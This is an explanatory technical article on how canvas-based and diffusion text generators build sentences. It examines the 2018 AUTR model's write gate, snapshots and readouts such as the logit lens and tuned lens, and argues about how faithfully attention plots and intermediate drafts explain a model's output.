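# Reading a neural text generator's memory and attention as it writes

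## Text generators that build a sentence in a memory

A neural text generator is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on numbers it has learned from examples. Most write one word after another, from the beginning. A smaller group keeps a whole sentence or passage in a working memory, changes it over many rounds, and outputs the words only at the end. Researchers often call this memory a canvas. It has a place for every word from the first round on, so anyone with access to the program can stop it partway and look at the unfinished text. They can also record the program's attention weights, the numbers that determine which parts of the text it uses or changes in each round. Researchers have used the unfinished text and the attention weights to explain how the program produced a sentence, but it is harder to establish whether those explanations are true.

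### Basic terms

A generator handles a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in its fixed vocabulary. Each of the five words in "she closed the door quietly" could be one token, but words often split into several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the German title of a paper by Einstein, whose 12 words make 27 tokens.

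The network cannot compute with the letters of "door", so it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, so the embedding of "door" is usually closer to that of "gate" than to that of "quietly". The network uses the embeddings to compute further vectors, called hidden states, which hold intermediate results. The hidden state at "closed" might encode that the subject is "she" and that an object should follow.

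To get from a hidden state back to a word, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose only three tokens could follow "she closed the", with logits of 2 for "door", 1 for "window" and 0 for "book". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

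A recurrent network repeats the same computation, passing its hidden state from each round to the next. After "she closed", its state is the state it had after "she", updated with "closed". The canvas models of 2015 to 2018 are recurrent. Large language models today mostly use the transformer, which can compute hidden states for many positions in parallel and moves information between positions through attention. Some generators also start from a latent vector, a short list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. The program draws this vector at random, and the network turns it into text. One vector might produce "she closed the door quietly", and a nearby one might produce "he shut the door softly".

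### Two ways of generating text

A left-to-right generator, or autoregressive model, computes probabilities for the first token, picks "she", appends it, runs again on "she", picks "closed", and so on. In symbols, it splits the probability of a text x into one factor per token, each depending only on the tokens before it:

p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Jurafsky and Martin call these the most common language models in use today. Such a model can't change a token once it has emitted it. If "closed" was a bad choice, the model can only continue from it, perhaps adding a correction later. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, count this among the method's basic limits, since an early error affects everything that follows.

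A canvas generator has all the positions in front of it from the start. The canvas consists of slots, one for each position in the text, and each round of updating is a step. At any step the model may change many slots at once. An invented run over the example sentence could go like this:

| After step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she | the | the | door | door |
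| 2 | she | opened | the | door | slowly |
| 3 | she | closed | the | door | slowly |
| 4 | she | closed | the | door | quietly |

Each row is a snapshot, the recorded state of the canvas after a given step. A snapshot has a version of the last word as well as the first, and it may have words that the finished sentence lacks, such as "opened" and "slowly" here. A left-to-right model leaves no comparable record. After three tokens it has produced only "she closed the", and all its earlier outputs are just shorter pieces of the final text. Its hidden states may well carry information about later words, but there is no slot where researchers can read it, so they need other methods to extract it.

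In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked a recent canvas model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By step 4, the top candidate for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in its reasoning further along the canvas, and the answer changed to 8, the correct answer and the only one shown in the finished text.

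### Where the canvas came from

The canvas began in image generation. In 2015 most neural image generators produced a whole picture in one pass. Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015), in *DRAW*, built a recurrent network that works on the picture over a fixed number of steps instead. With c_t for the canvas after step t and h_t for the network's hidden state at that step, the rule is

c_t = c_(t−1) + write(h_t)

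At each step the network receives a fresh random latent vector, updates its hidden state, and uses that state to compute values that it adds to the canvas. A later step can cancel an earlier one by adding a negative number. After the last step, a squashing function converts every entry of the canvas into a number between 0 and 1. For a black-and-white picture, this number is the probability that the pixel is on.

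Attention in DRAW works like a movable window. The hidden state sets the window's position, zoom and blur, and the write operation changes the canvas only inside the window. A matching read operation selects part of a real picture for the encoder, the half of the network that compresses pictures into latent vectors during training. The trained network generates without the encoder, so a DRAW generation sequence shows only write operations.

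In their figures for handwritten digits, Gregor and colleagues printed successive canvases in a row, with a red rectangle around the window at each step. The lines of the digit appear bit by bit, "much like a person with a pen". When the network had to draw two digits in one picture, it typically drew one and then the other. They trained another version without selective attention, in which every step could alter the whole canvas. That version produced a blurry digit and sharpened it everywhere at once.

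Selective attention also improved the model, lowering the bound on the information needed to encode a test image from 87.40 nats to 80.97 (a nat is a unit of information, like the bit, and lower is better). Both versions ended with recognisable digits but drew them in quite different ways. The pen-like tracing is due in large part to the attention mechanism, which lets each step change only a patch of the canvas, so a viewer would be wrong to take it as something the network learned about handwriting during training.

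Three years later, *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (Shah, Zheng and Barber, 2018) applied the idea to text with AUTR, a recurrent model whose canvas has one slot per word.

### Diffusion language models

Most canvas generators today are diffusion language models, which are trained to repair real text that has been damaged. In the simplest kind, masked diffusion, the training program picks a rate t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability t. At t = 0.4, the example sentence loses two of its five tokens on average and might become "she ___ the door ___". The network assigns probabilities to the possible tokens for each gap, and training raises the probability of the true one. Training also weights each text by 1/t to even out the difference between texts with many gaps and texts with few.

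To generate text, the program starts with a canvas filled with masks. The network predicts a token for every slot, and the program keeps, or "commits", a few of them, often the most confident ones. These steps repeat until no masks remain.

In plain masked diffusion, a committed token cannot change. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that the network's training examples never include one in which a better word replaces a word already in place. Many current models therefore add remasking, which masks some filled slots again so that the network can make new predictions for them. Even without remasking, an inspector can see more than with a left-to-right model. The slots fill in no fixed order, and the network guesses a token for every slot still masked, so the guesses and the committed tokens together form a full draft at each step.

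The main alternative is uniform-state diffusion, which corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Generation starts from a canvas of random tokens. Since any token might be noise, the network can revise any of them at any step. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) illustrates this with a stylised two-slot canvas that changes from "blue moon" to "dark cloud" to "red sunset".

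Snapshots from diffusion models need careful interpretation. Within one step, the program samples each slot separately, so each choice takes account of the old canvas but not of the other choices made in that step. This can produce a clash like "she sell", an example from Kuleshov and colleagues, where "she sells" and "they sell" were both reasonable. A garbled draft may therefore come from the sampling and be poor evidence of what the network had computed. For long texts, most current systems refine one block, freeze it, and move on to the next, so they work left to right, block by block. A "whole draft" from such a model is a draft of the current block. The three open models that Kuleshov and colleagues compare use blocks of 16, 32 and 256 tokens.

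### Write attention and read attention

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a typical attention mechanism as a weighted sum over a set of inputs, with another part of the network computing the weights. The word "attention" covers weights that have two different functions.

Write attention sets how much of each slot's content the network replaces at a step. Suppose slot 5 of the example holds the number 2 (a real slot holds hundreds of numbers), the network's new value for it is 7, and the write weight is 0.8. The slot then holds 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. With a weight of 0, it would still hold 2.

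Read attention sets how much each position contributes to a computation. To compute what belongs in slot 5, the network might add 0.7 times the vector for "closed" to 0.1 times each of the vectors for "she", "the" and "door". It uses this mixture in the next calculation and leaves the canvas unchanged.

*CanvasGAN* (Singh and Agrawal, 2018), a picture generator from the same year as AUTR, has separate read and write operations. It draws a picture from a caption in several steps. At each step it reads the caption with one set of weights, builds a patch from what it read, and adds the patch to the canvas in an amount set by a separate number, γ. For a caption about an orange flower with five petals, the heaviest read weights were around the word "orange". Those weights show which words contributed to the patch, but not where on the canvas the colour went.

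Write weights and read weights also differ as evidence. A write weight of 0.8 determines how much of a slot's old contents is replaced, because the update rule uses the number directly, though the word there may stay the same if the new contents resemble the old. A read weight of 0.7 on "closed" is that vector's share of a mixture, and later calculations can amplify that share, cancel it or leave it unused. The long dispute over whether attention explains a model's output is about read weights, and diffusion language models built on transformers have only read weights. In DiffusionGemma, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, every position on the canvas can attend to every other, and a separate sampling rule determines which tokens stay. The closest equivalent to a write weight in such a model is the record of which slots changed.

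### What an inspector may want to know

Someone who stops a canvas generator partway can inspect what the memory holds at that step. If the slots contain tokens, they can be read directly. If they contain vectors, as in AUTR, the inspector needs a readout, a procedure that turns the numbers into words, and a different readout may give different words. The inspector can also find the order in which the model settled the text by comparing snapshots and noting when each slot last changed. In the invented run above, "closed" was in place by step 3 and "quietly" only by step 4.

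The snapshots alone cannot show whether the verb led to the adverb. The choice of "closed" may have made "quietly" more likely, or the latent vector or the user's prompt may have favored a quiet scene from the start, with the verb merely settling sooner. Both explanations fit the same four rows. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened with a different verb, which a recording of one run cannot show.

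Engels and colleagues similarly distinguish variable transparency, whether people understand the snapshots of a model's state, from algorithmic transparency, whether they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output. They judge algorithmic transparency harder to achieve for diffusion models than for left-to-right ones, because every prediction on the canvas can change at every step.

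A causal explanation of a model's output can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful causal claim correctly identifies what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight was false. The researchers therefore ruled out human judgement in tests of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

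The alternative is to intervene by deliberately changing the model's internal state. One could put "slammed" in slot 2 after step 3, let the model finish, and repeat this many times with and without the change. If "quietly" appears just as often either way, the verb did not cause it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in terms of such tests. An explanation that scores parts of the input is faithful if the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. The model's training must also have covered the altered states, since an unfamiliar state might produce an odd result for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise calls for predictions about altered cases, tested by altering the model and observing what it does.

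No such test is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every available measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and notes that results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. They proposed asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

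## AUTR, a 2018 model whose memory can be read as it writes

AUTR stands for Attentive Unsupervised Text (W)riter. Shah and colleagues built it to write single sentences of up to 40 words, and today's models write far better. AUTR is still the easiest canvas model to study in full, because its whole procedure fits in a few equations and it has write attention in the strict sense. It also makes only one random choice, the latent vector, before it picks words.

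### How AUTR writes a sentence

The canvas has 40 slots, one for each word position. Each slot holds 300 numbers, the same size as a word embedding, which are the model's running estimate of the embedding for the word in that position. If a sentence has fewer than 40 words, the remaining slots contain padding.

The program first draws the latent vector z, a list of 50 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It sets the canvas C and the hidden state h to zero. Then it runs for T steps, a number the designers fix in advance. Each step begins with a new hidden state:

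h(t) = f(z, h(t−1), C(t−1))

Here f is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. The canvas is one of its inputs, so what the network has written near the end of the sentence can affect what it writes near the beginning. Shah and colleagues credit this feedback with keeping the sentence coherent over long distances.

Next the network works out how strongly to write to each slot. It computes a score a_l(t) for every slot l from the hidden state. An ordinary softmax could turn these scores into write weights, but AUTR uses a modified one that favors slots with little writing in them. Every slot starts with an allowance of 1, and each write uses some of it up:

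s_l(t) = 1 − [g_l(1) + … + g_l(t−1)]

The write weight, which the paper calls the gate, is then

g_l(t) = s_l(t) × exp(a_l(t)) s_l(t) / Σ_k exp(a_k(t)) s_k(t)

Inside the fraction, the allowance gives a nearly full slot less weight than an emptier one with the same score. Outside it, the allowance caps each write at what the slot has left, because the fraction is never more than 1. A slot's weights over all the steps therefore never add up to more than 1, and a slot whose total reached 1 could not be changed again. Shah and colleagues report that this gate did better than the ordinary softmax, but they give no figures for the difference.

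The network then blends new content into the canvas:

C_l(t) = (1 − g_l(t)) C_l(t−1) + g_l(t) u_l(t)

The new content u_l(t) is the hidden state multiplied by a learned matrix, W_u.

After the last step, the program turns the canvas into words, from left to right. For each position it adds up three vectors:

b_l = C_l(T) + W_x x̃_l + W_z z

C_l(T) is the final content of the slot. The vector x̃_l is a weighted average of the embeddings of the words already chosen, and W_z z comes straight from the latent vector and is the same at every position. The matrices W_x and W_z are learned. The probability of word a at position l is

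p(x_l = a) = exp(e(a)·b_l) / Σ_v exp(e(v)·b_l)

where e(a) is the embedding of the word and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The dot product e(a)·b_l is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so the likeliest words are those whose embeddings fit b_l best.

The weights inside x̃_l are a limited form of read attention. The network computes them from z alone, so the third word's weight in choosing the seventh doesn't depend on what the third word is. Shah and colleagues first tried choosing every word independently, as DRAW does with pixels, but neighboring words didn't fit together. So although AUTR can write to its canvas in any order, it chooses the final words from left to right, like an ordinary language model.

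### The gate with three slots

If a canvas has only three slots and their scores at the first step are 2, 1 and 0, the gate gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gate is an ordinary softmax at this step because all three allowances are still 1.

At the second step, suppose the scores are 0, 1 and 1. The allowances are now 0.335, 0.755 and 0.910. Multiplying each by the exponential of its score gives 0.335, 2.053 and 2.474, and dividing by their total gives 0.069, 0.422 and 0.509. Multiplying by the allowances again gives weights of 0.023, 0.319 and 0.463. An ordinary softmax would have given 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. Slots 2 and 3 have the same score, but slot 3 gets more weight because it has more of its allowance left. Slot 1 gets very little because its score is low and the first step used up two-thirds of its allowance.

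How much of the first step's content is still there at the end? Substituting the first update into the second gives

C_l(2) = g_l(1) (1 − g_l(2)) u_l(1) + g_l(2) u_l(2)

The second step has shrunk the first step's content by a factor of 1 − g_l(2). With more steps, every later write shrinks it again, so the direct share of step t in a slot's final content is

g_l(t) × (1 − g_l(t+1)) × … × (1 − g_l(T))

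*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) expands an LSTM's internal memory in the same way. Each past input is weighted by its own write gate times all the later "keep" gates, so the weight can only fall over time. When the two gates are tied to add up to 1, the memory becomes a weighted average. AUTR's canvas is also a weighted average, with its initial zeros taking the remaining weight.

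| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write weight at step 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Write weight at step 2 | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.463 |
| Cumulative attention (sum of the two) | 0.688 | 0.564 | 0.553 |
| Direct share of step 1 in the final content | 0.650 | 0.167 | 0.048 |
| Direct share of step 2 in the final content | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.463 |
| Share of the initial zeros | 0.327 | 0.514 | 0.489 |

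Shah and colleagues plot cumulative attention (the third row), which is easy to mistake for a record of what the slots contain. It never goes down, so it can't show a later step overwriting an earlier one. In slot 3, the first step's weight of 0.090 stays in the total, although only 0.048 of its content survives. Cumulative attention can also misrank slots by how much written content they hold. Slot 2 has a higher total than slot 3 (0.564 against 0.553) but holds less written content (0.486 against 0.511).

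The gap widens when the network writes in many small portions. One write of 0.8 into an empty slot leaves 80% new content there, while eight writes of 0.1 leave only 57%, because each write dilutes the earlier ones. The plot would show both slots in the same shade.

A slot's cumulative attention measures how much the slot can still change. If the total has reached 0.9, the slot's later weights can add up to no more than 0.1, so later steps can replace at most a tenth of its content. The cap in the gate guarantees this for every sentence AUTR writes. However, the limit applies to the numbers in the slot, and a small change in them can still change which of two close candidates AUTR chooses. A new word earlier in the sentence can then alter the words after it.

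Direct shares don't account for the size of the vectors, so a large vector with a share of 0.1 may matter more than a small one with a share of 0.5. They also don't measure indirect influence. What the network writes at step 1 goes back into the hidden state and may shape everything it writes afterwards, even in slots where the direct share of step 1 is close to zero.

### Training and results

Shah and colleagues trained AUTR on the Book Corpus, a collection of sentences from 11,038 unpublished books. They limited the vocabulary to 20,000 words and used only sentences of at most 40 words, which left 53 million sentences. They trained on 90% of these and tested on the rest, with T set to 30 or 40.

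The AUTR paper compares AUTR with Gen-RNN, the paper's name for the model in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015). Gen-RNN also starts from a latent vector, but it has no canvas and writes one word per step. The versions compared are similar in size, with 10.9 million parameters in AUTR and 10.3 million in Gen-RNN.

Both models train in tandem with an encoder, a network that reads a real sentence and outputs a range of plausible values for z. The program draws a z from this range, and training pushes the generator to give the original sentence a high probability. The exact probability of a sentence would require averaging over every possible z, which is not feasible. Training therefore maximizes a quantity that is never higher than the logarithm of that probability, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

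ELBO = E[log p(x | z)] − KL

The first term measures how well the generator can recover the sentence from z. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this sentence differs from the normal distribution that z comes from when the model writes freely. It penalizes storing information about the sentence in z. If the encoder gave that normal distribution for every sentence, the KL would be 0.

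When Bowman and colleagues trained their text model in the straightforward way, the KL nearly always fell to zero, and the generator ignored z and behaved like a plain language model. One of their remedies was word dropout, which replaces some of the preceding words with an "unknown" token during training, so that the generator has to get the missing information from z.

Perplexity, the other measure, restates the ELBO per token. A model that always chose among 40 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 40. The test results follow, with ELBO and KL in nats per sentence.

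| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | ELBO (higher is better) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-RNN, 30% word dropout | 41.9 | −52.3 | 7.1 |
| AUTR, no dropout, T = 30 | 37.4 | −50.7 | 8.0 |
| AUTR, no dropout, T = 40 | 37.4 | −50.7 | 7.8 |
| AUTR, 30% word dropout, T = 30 | 39.9 | −51.6 | 14.0 |
| AUTR, 30% word dropout, T = 40 | 39.6 | −51.5 | 13.8 |

AUTR leads in every row, but part of its largest lead, 1.6 nats, is due to the missing dropout. With 30% dropout on both sides, the lead shrinks to about 0.8 nats. The table also includes no plain language model. Bowman and colleagues had found that one slightly beat their latent-variable model on a standard set of newspaper text, at 100 nats against 101, though the 101 is a bound and the true figure may be a little lower. So AUTR improved on a rival with a latent vector, but the table doesn't show whether a canvas makes for a better language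 model in general.

The KL column matters more for reading the canvas. A KL of 8 nats is enough for z to identify one of roughly 3,000 equally likely alternatives, and 14 nats is enough for one of about 1.2 million. AUTR's KL stays well above zero even without dropout, so z carries a good deal of information about the sentence before the network writes anything.

AUTR does as well with 30 steps as with 40, so it needs fewer steps than it has slots. Shah and colleagues therefore call it computationally efficient. With 40 steps it is slightly slower than Gen-RNN, taking 0.06 seconds per sentence compared with 0.05.

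They also tested how well the models fill in missing words. They removed 30% of the words from each test sentence and put random guesses in the gaps. The program then inferred a z from the patched sentence, chose new words for the gaps to suit that z, and repeated both steps until the result stopped changing. It did this from 50 starting guesses and kept the version with the best bound. AUTR recovered 34.1% of the missing words and Gen-RNN 31.9%. The test was strict because only the original word counted as correct. In a sentence that began "I want to draw you again", both models put "see" in place of "draw", which is good English but was marked wrong.

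### What the snapshots showed

To watch the model write, Shah and colleagues stopped it after steps 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 and applied the readout to the canvas as it stood. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences (15 of them in this case) while it moves from left to right, and so approximates the most probable sentence overall. They published two such sequences. One of them turned out like this, with the punctuation tidied up:

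| After step | Words read from the canvas |
|---|---|
| 8 | witty banter witty banter witty banter … |
| 16 | buttons undone blouse undone ties loosened ties tying … |
| 24 | "don't change the subject change things differently … |
| 32 | "don't have any idea, but this is … (end of sentence) |
| 40 | "don't have a chance to think about it," she said with a smile. (end of sentence) |

The other sequence ends with a man calling something a good idea. An earlier snapshot contains the word "moving", and the last one contains the phrase "motioning to get out of the".

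They also plotted the cumulative attention on every slot at every step for the sentence in the table. From this plot they concluded that the model "appears to" spend about 15 steps setting the sentence's length and the other 25 filling in the words from left to right, although it could fill them in any order. The sentence is 19 tokens long, including punctuation marks and the end-of-sentence marker.

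They also observed from the snapshots that the model can change the length of a sentence as it writes, by moving the end marker and adding or removing words. They found that it can detect features of the unfinished text too, such as the quotation mark that is open at step 32 and closed at step 40.

This account is appealing, and it resembles how a person might plan a sentence before writing it down. Shah and colleagues did not test whether it is true of the model, so the points below are inferences from their equations and examples.

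### Where the length comes from

DRAW draws a new random vector at every step, but AUTR draws z once, and everything up to the final canvas follows from it by fixed arithmetic. Beam search involves no chance either. The finished sentence in the table, including its length, was therefore determined before step 1, so in one sense the first 15 steps don't settle the length. The network may still work out the length during those steps, as a calculator works out a product that its inputs already determine. Or z may hold the length in a form that the network only has to copy.

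Some evidence for copying comes from *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?* (Bosc and Vincent, 2020), which examined what latent vectors store in models of the same family as Gen-RNN. Bosc and Vincent compared these models with a plain language model at each word position and found that knowing z made words easier to predict mainly at the start and near the end of the sentence. With a KL of around 8 nats, about the same as AUTR's without dropout, the error at these positions fell by around half. They concluded that such models are biased towards memorizing the first few words and the sentence length.

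AUTR has a different generator, so the finding may not fully apply to it. But it uses the same kind of encoder as Gen-RNN, and Shah and colleagues remark that the latent vectors of both models seem to capture length as well as meaning. Their reconstruction examples, in which AUTR encodes a real sentence and then regenerates it from z, also resemble what Bosc and Vincent describe. "Unable to stop herself, she briefly, gently, touched his hand" came back as "unable to stop herself, she leaned forward, and touched his eyes". "He handed her the slip of paper" came back as "he handed her a piece of paper". The openings are preserved better than the rest, although four published examples are too few to conclude much from.

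Other text generators also have information about length early. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's first step already gives a good estimate of how long its answer will be, and *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (Rossi, Cirò and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt alone contains enough information for a usable estimate. These findings make it more believable that AUTR has information about its length early, but they are little help in judging whether it needs 15 steps to get that information.

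The snapshots don't fit the 15-step account very well. At steps 16 and 24, after the length is supposed to be settled, the printed text trails off without an end marker. At step 32, an end marker follows what looks like an ordinary ellipsis at the end of a line of dialogue. If so, the sentence was 12 tokens long then and grew to 19 in the last eight steps. The dots could also stand for words left out of the figure, in which case the length at step 32 is unknown. The observation that the model moves its end marker around also counts against the 15-step account. The attention plot and the word snapshots may reflect different things. The network could have finished most of its writing to the slots past the nineteenth by step 15, while the readout kept placing the end marker elsewhere because the earlier slots were still unfinished.

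### Why the canvas fills gradually

The sentence takes shape over many steps mainly because the gate limits how much the network can write at each step, rather than because the network learned to work that way. At any step, the fractions in the gate formula add up to 1 over all the slots, and the allowances can only reduce them, so the write weights add up to at most 1. One step can completely rewrite one slot or half-rewrite two, but no more.

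Giving 19 slots a full write each therefore takes at least 19 steps. The published account has 25 steps for the 19 tokens, not far above that minimum. The network need not write every slot in full, since the readout can also use other information, but any network with this gate would have to spread its writing across steps.

Shah and colleagues mention that when they removed this limit by replacing the attention with a fixed rule for updating the canvas, the network stopped making use of its steps and overwrote everything at the final one. Training alone had not made the network build the sentence up on the canvas, because it could do the work in its hidden state and write the result at the end. The gate prevents this, since the last step can write at most one slot's worth across all 40 slots. DRAW's pen-like strokes similarly came from its attention mechanism.

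The paper doesn't specify whether the network computes separate new content for each slot. If it did, the matrix W_u would have to turn 500 hidden numbers into 40 × 300 new ones, which takes 6 million parameters. The embeddings of 20,000 words take another 6 million, but the model has only 10.9 million in total. The network therefore probably writes the same vector to every slot at a given step and varies only the amount. In that case, it would need many steps just to make the slots different from one another.

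None of this forces the network to write from left to right. The gate formula treats all slots alike, and the program doesn't choose any words until the canvas is complete, so the network could write the last slot first. The order is the part of the account that doesn't follow from the equations. If the order held up over many sentences, it would be something AUTR had learned.

### What the readout adds

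The words in the snapshots come from the readout, and two of the three vectors it adds together come from outside the canvas. With a completely empty canvas, the formula becomes

b_l = W_x x̃_l + W_z z

This is enough to produce text. The model generates the first word from the latent vector, the next word from the latent vector and the first word, and so on to the end. Applying the readout before step 1 would produce a string of words, which a reader might well take for the model's first draft.

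The snapshot from step 8 is close to this situation. Eight steps can distribute at most eight units of writing over 40 slots, so the average slot still consists of at least 80% zeros. The readout repeats "witty banter" over and over, as one would expect if the canvas contributed little, because the term from z is the same at every position and the average of the previous words hardly changes once they start to repeat. Shared content in the slots could also cause this repetition. Either way, it would be rash to say that the model began with the idea of banter and later dropped it.

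The ELBO depends only on the canvas after step T, so the readout was never trained on a half-written canvas. A slot at step 16 may hold a faint mixture of vectors unlike anything in the readout's training, and the closest words in the vocabulary may describe it poorly. The network may also have stored something definite about the sentence in a form that only later steps can use, which the readout would show as nonsense or miss altogether. By step 32 the canvas is much closer to the kind used to train the readout, so the words are more reliable.

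The closed quotation mark illustrates the difficulty. Shah and colleagues say the network noticed the open mark and then closed it. That could have happened, since the canvas feeds into the hidden state, but the readout could also have produced the closing mark. At the position after "think about it", the average x̃_l already includes the opening mark, which can raise the probability of a closing one. The latent vector might also have represented a line of dialogue from the start, in which case it led to both marks and the first did not cause the second. Novels contain many sentences that end with "she said", so a model trained on them has many chances to learn the pattern in any of these ways.

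### One plotted sentence

The division into 15 steps and 25 steps comes from a single attention plot, for a sentence the researchers chose to display, and they qualify the length with "in this case". The plot can't show whether a sentence of 8 or 35 tokens would divide the same way, or whether the 30-step version of AUTR would shorten the early phase, the later one or both.

Making more plots would have taken little time, since AUTR could have written 10,000 sentences in ten minutes at 0.06 seconds each, and the program computes every write weight anyway. One could then have counted how often the slots fill from left to right, and compared the step at which attention on the late slots levels off with the step at which the end marker stops moving. If the two came at about the same time across thousands of sentences, the claim about length would have a much firmer basis, but the evidence would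 still only be about timing. Showing that the early steps fix the length would take an intervention, such as altering the canvas after step 15 and checking whether the sentence still ends at the nineteenth token.

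## Turning an unfinished memory into readable words

After step 16, AUTR's canvas is a table of 40 × 300 = 12,000 numbers. Shah and colleagues used only one of several possible readouts to turn these numbers into words. The choice of readout also matters for diffusion language models. Their canvas usually holds tokens, but some also pass vectors from step to step, and all compute hidden states within each step.

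### The nearest word

The simplest readout compares a slot's vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and prints the closest word. This assumes the slot holds something like a word embedding. That seems right for AUTR, but Shah and colleagues mention that the embedding of the word the model finally picks can differ significantly from the slot's vector.

AUTR also scores words by dot product rather than by distance, and the dot product favors long vectors. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "door" at (1, 1) and "gate" at (3, 1), and a slot held (1, 1). The nearest word would be "door", at distance zero, but the dot products would be 2 for "door" and 4 for "gate". Based on the slot's contents alone, AUTR would favor "gate".

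A nearest-word readout also prints a word for every vector, even a meaningless one. An empty slot, all zeros, comes out as whichever word has the shortest embedding. The printed word also leaves out most of what the vector contains. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studied continuous prompts, vectors that researchers train and feed to a language model in place of written instructions. It includes a proof that infinitely many such prompts have the same nearest words. Prompts with the same nearest words can make the model perform quite different tasks, so two slots that both read "door" may affect later steps differently.

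### The output layer and beam search

The model's own output layer is usually a better choice, because it produces the words that end up in the text. Using it assumes that the state resembles those it was trained on. In AUTR, this is true only of the canvas after the last step, as the previous section explained. The assumption holds better for diffusion models, because their output layers are trained on text with every amount of damage, including half-finished canvases.

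The usual mistake with this readout is to print only the top token. A slot with probability 0.34 on "door" and 0.33 on "gate" then looks the same as a slot with 0.99 on "door". Printing the probabilities next to the words avoids this.

Beam search, which Shah and colleagues used for AUTR, looks for the most probable draft as a whole and assumes that the slots belong to one sentence. This makes sense for AUTR, where each word's probability depends on the words before it. But if four slots hold definite words and the rest hold almost nothing, beam search can still return a fluent sentence, and a reader can't tell which parts came from the canvas. It also prints only one draft, even though a very different one may be almost as probable. AUTR's search keeps 15 candidates, so printing several would show how far they agree.

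Within one step, a diffusion model predicts the token in each slot separately. Choosing the top token in each slot therefore gives the most probable draft, and beam search can't find a more probable one.

### The logit lens

Most of a diffusion model's computation happens inside a step, as the network passes each slot's hidden state through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state:

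h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the network rescales the result (an operation called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U to get the logits. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, does the same with the hidden state from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

The lens leaves out the updates that later layers will make. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of a 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The lens may show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and in first place only at the last layer.

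The lens assumes that a middle layer stores its information in the format the output layer takes as input. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails in left-to-right models. They describe "representational drift", in which the same feature may be represented differently at different layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, even in a version designed to work better on that model family.

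The lens also favors some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. So if the lens prints a word at layer 10, an inspector should check whether it prints that word there for every text.

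In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the input token. This error is easy to miss on a canvas. If slot 2 already holds "closed" and the lens prints "closed" at layer 5, the network may have recomputed the word and got the same result, or the lens may only be repeating the input.

Even a correct lens reading doesn't show that the model uses what the lens finds. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

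### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a remedy, the tuned lens. It adds a translator for each layer, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

To train the translators, the researchers kept the model fixed, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family they tried.

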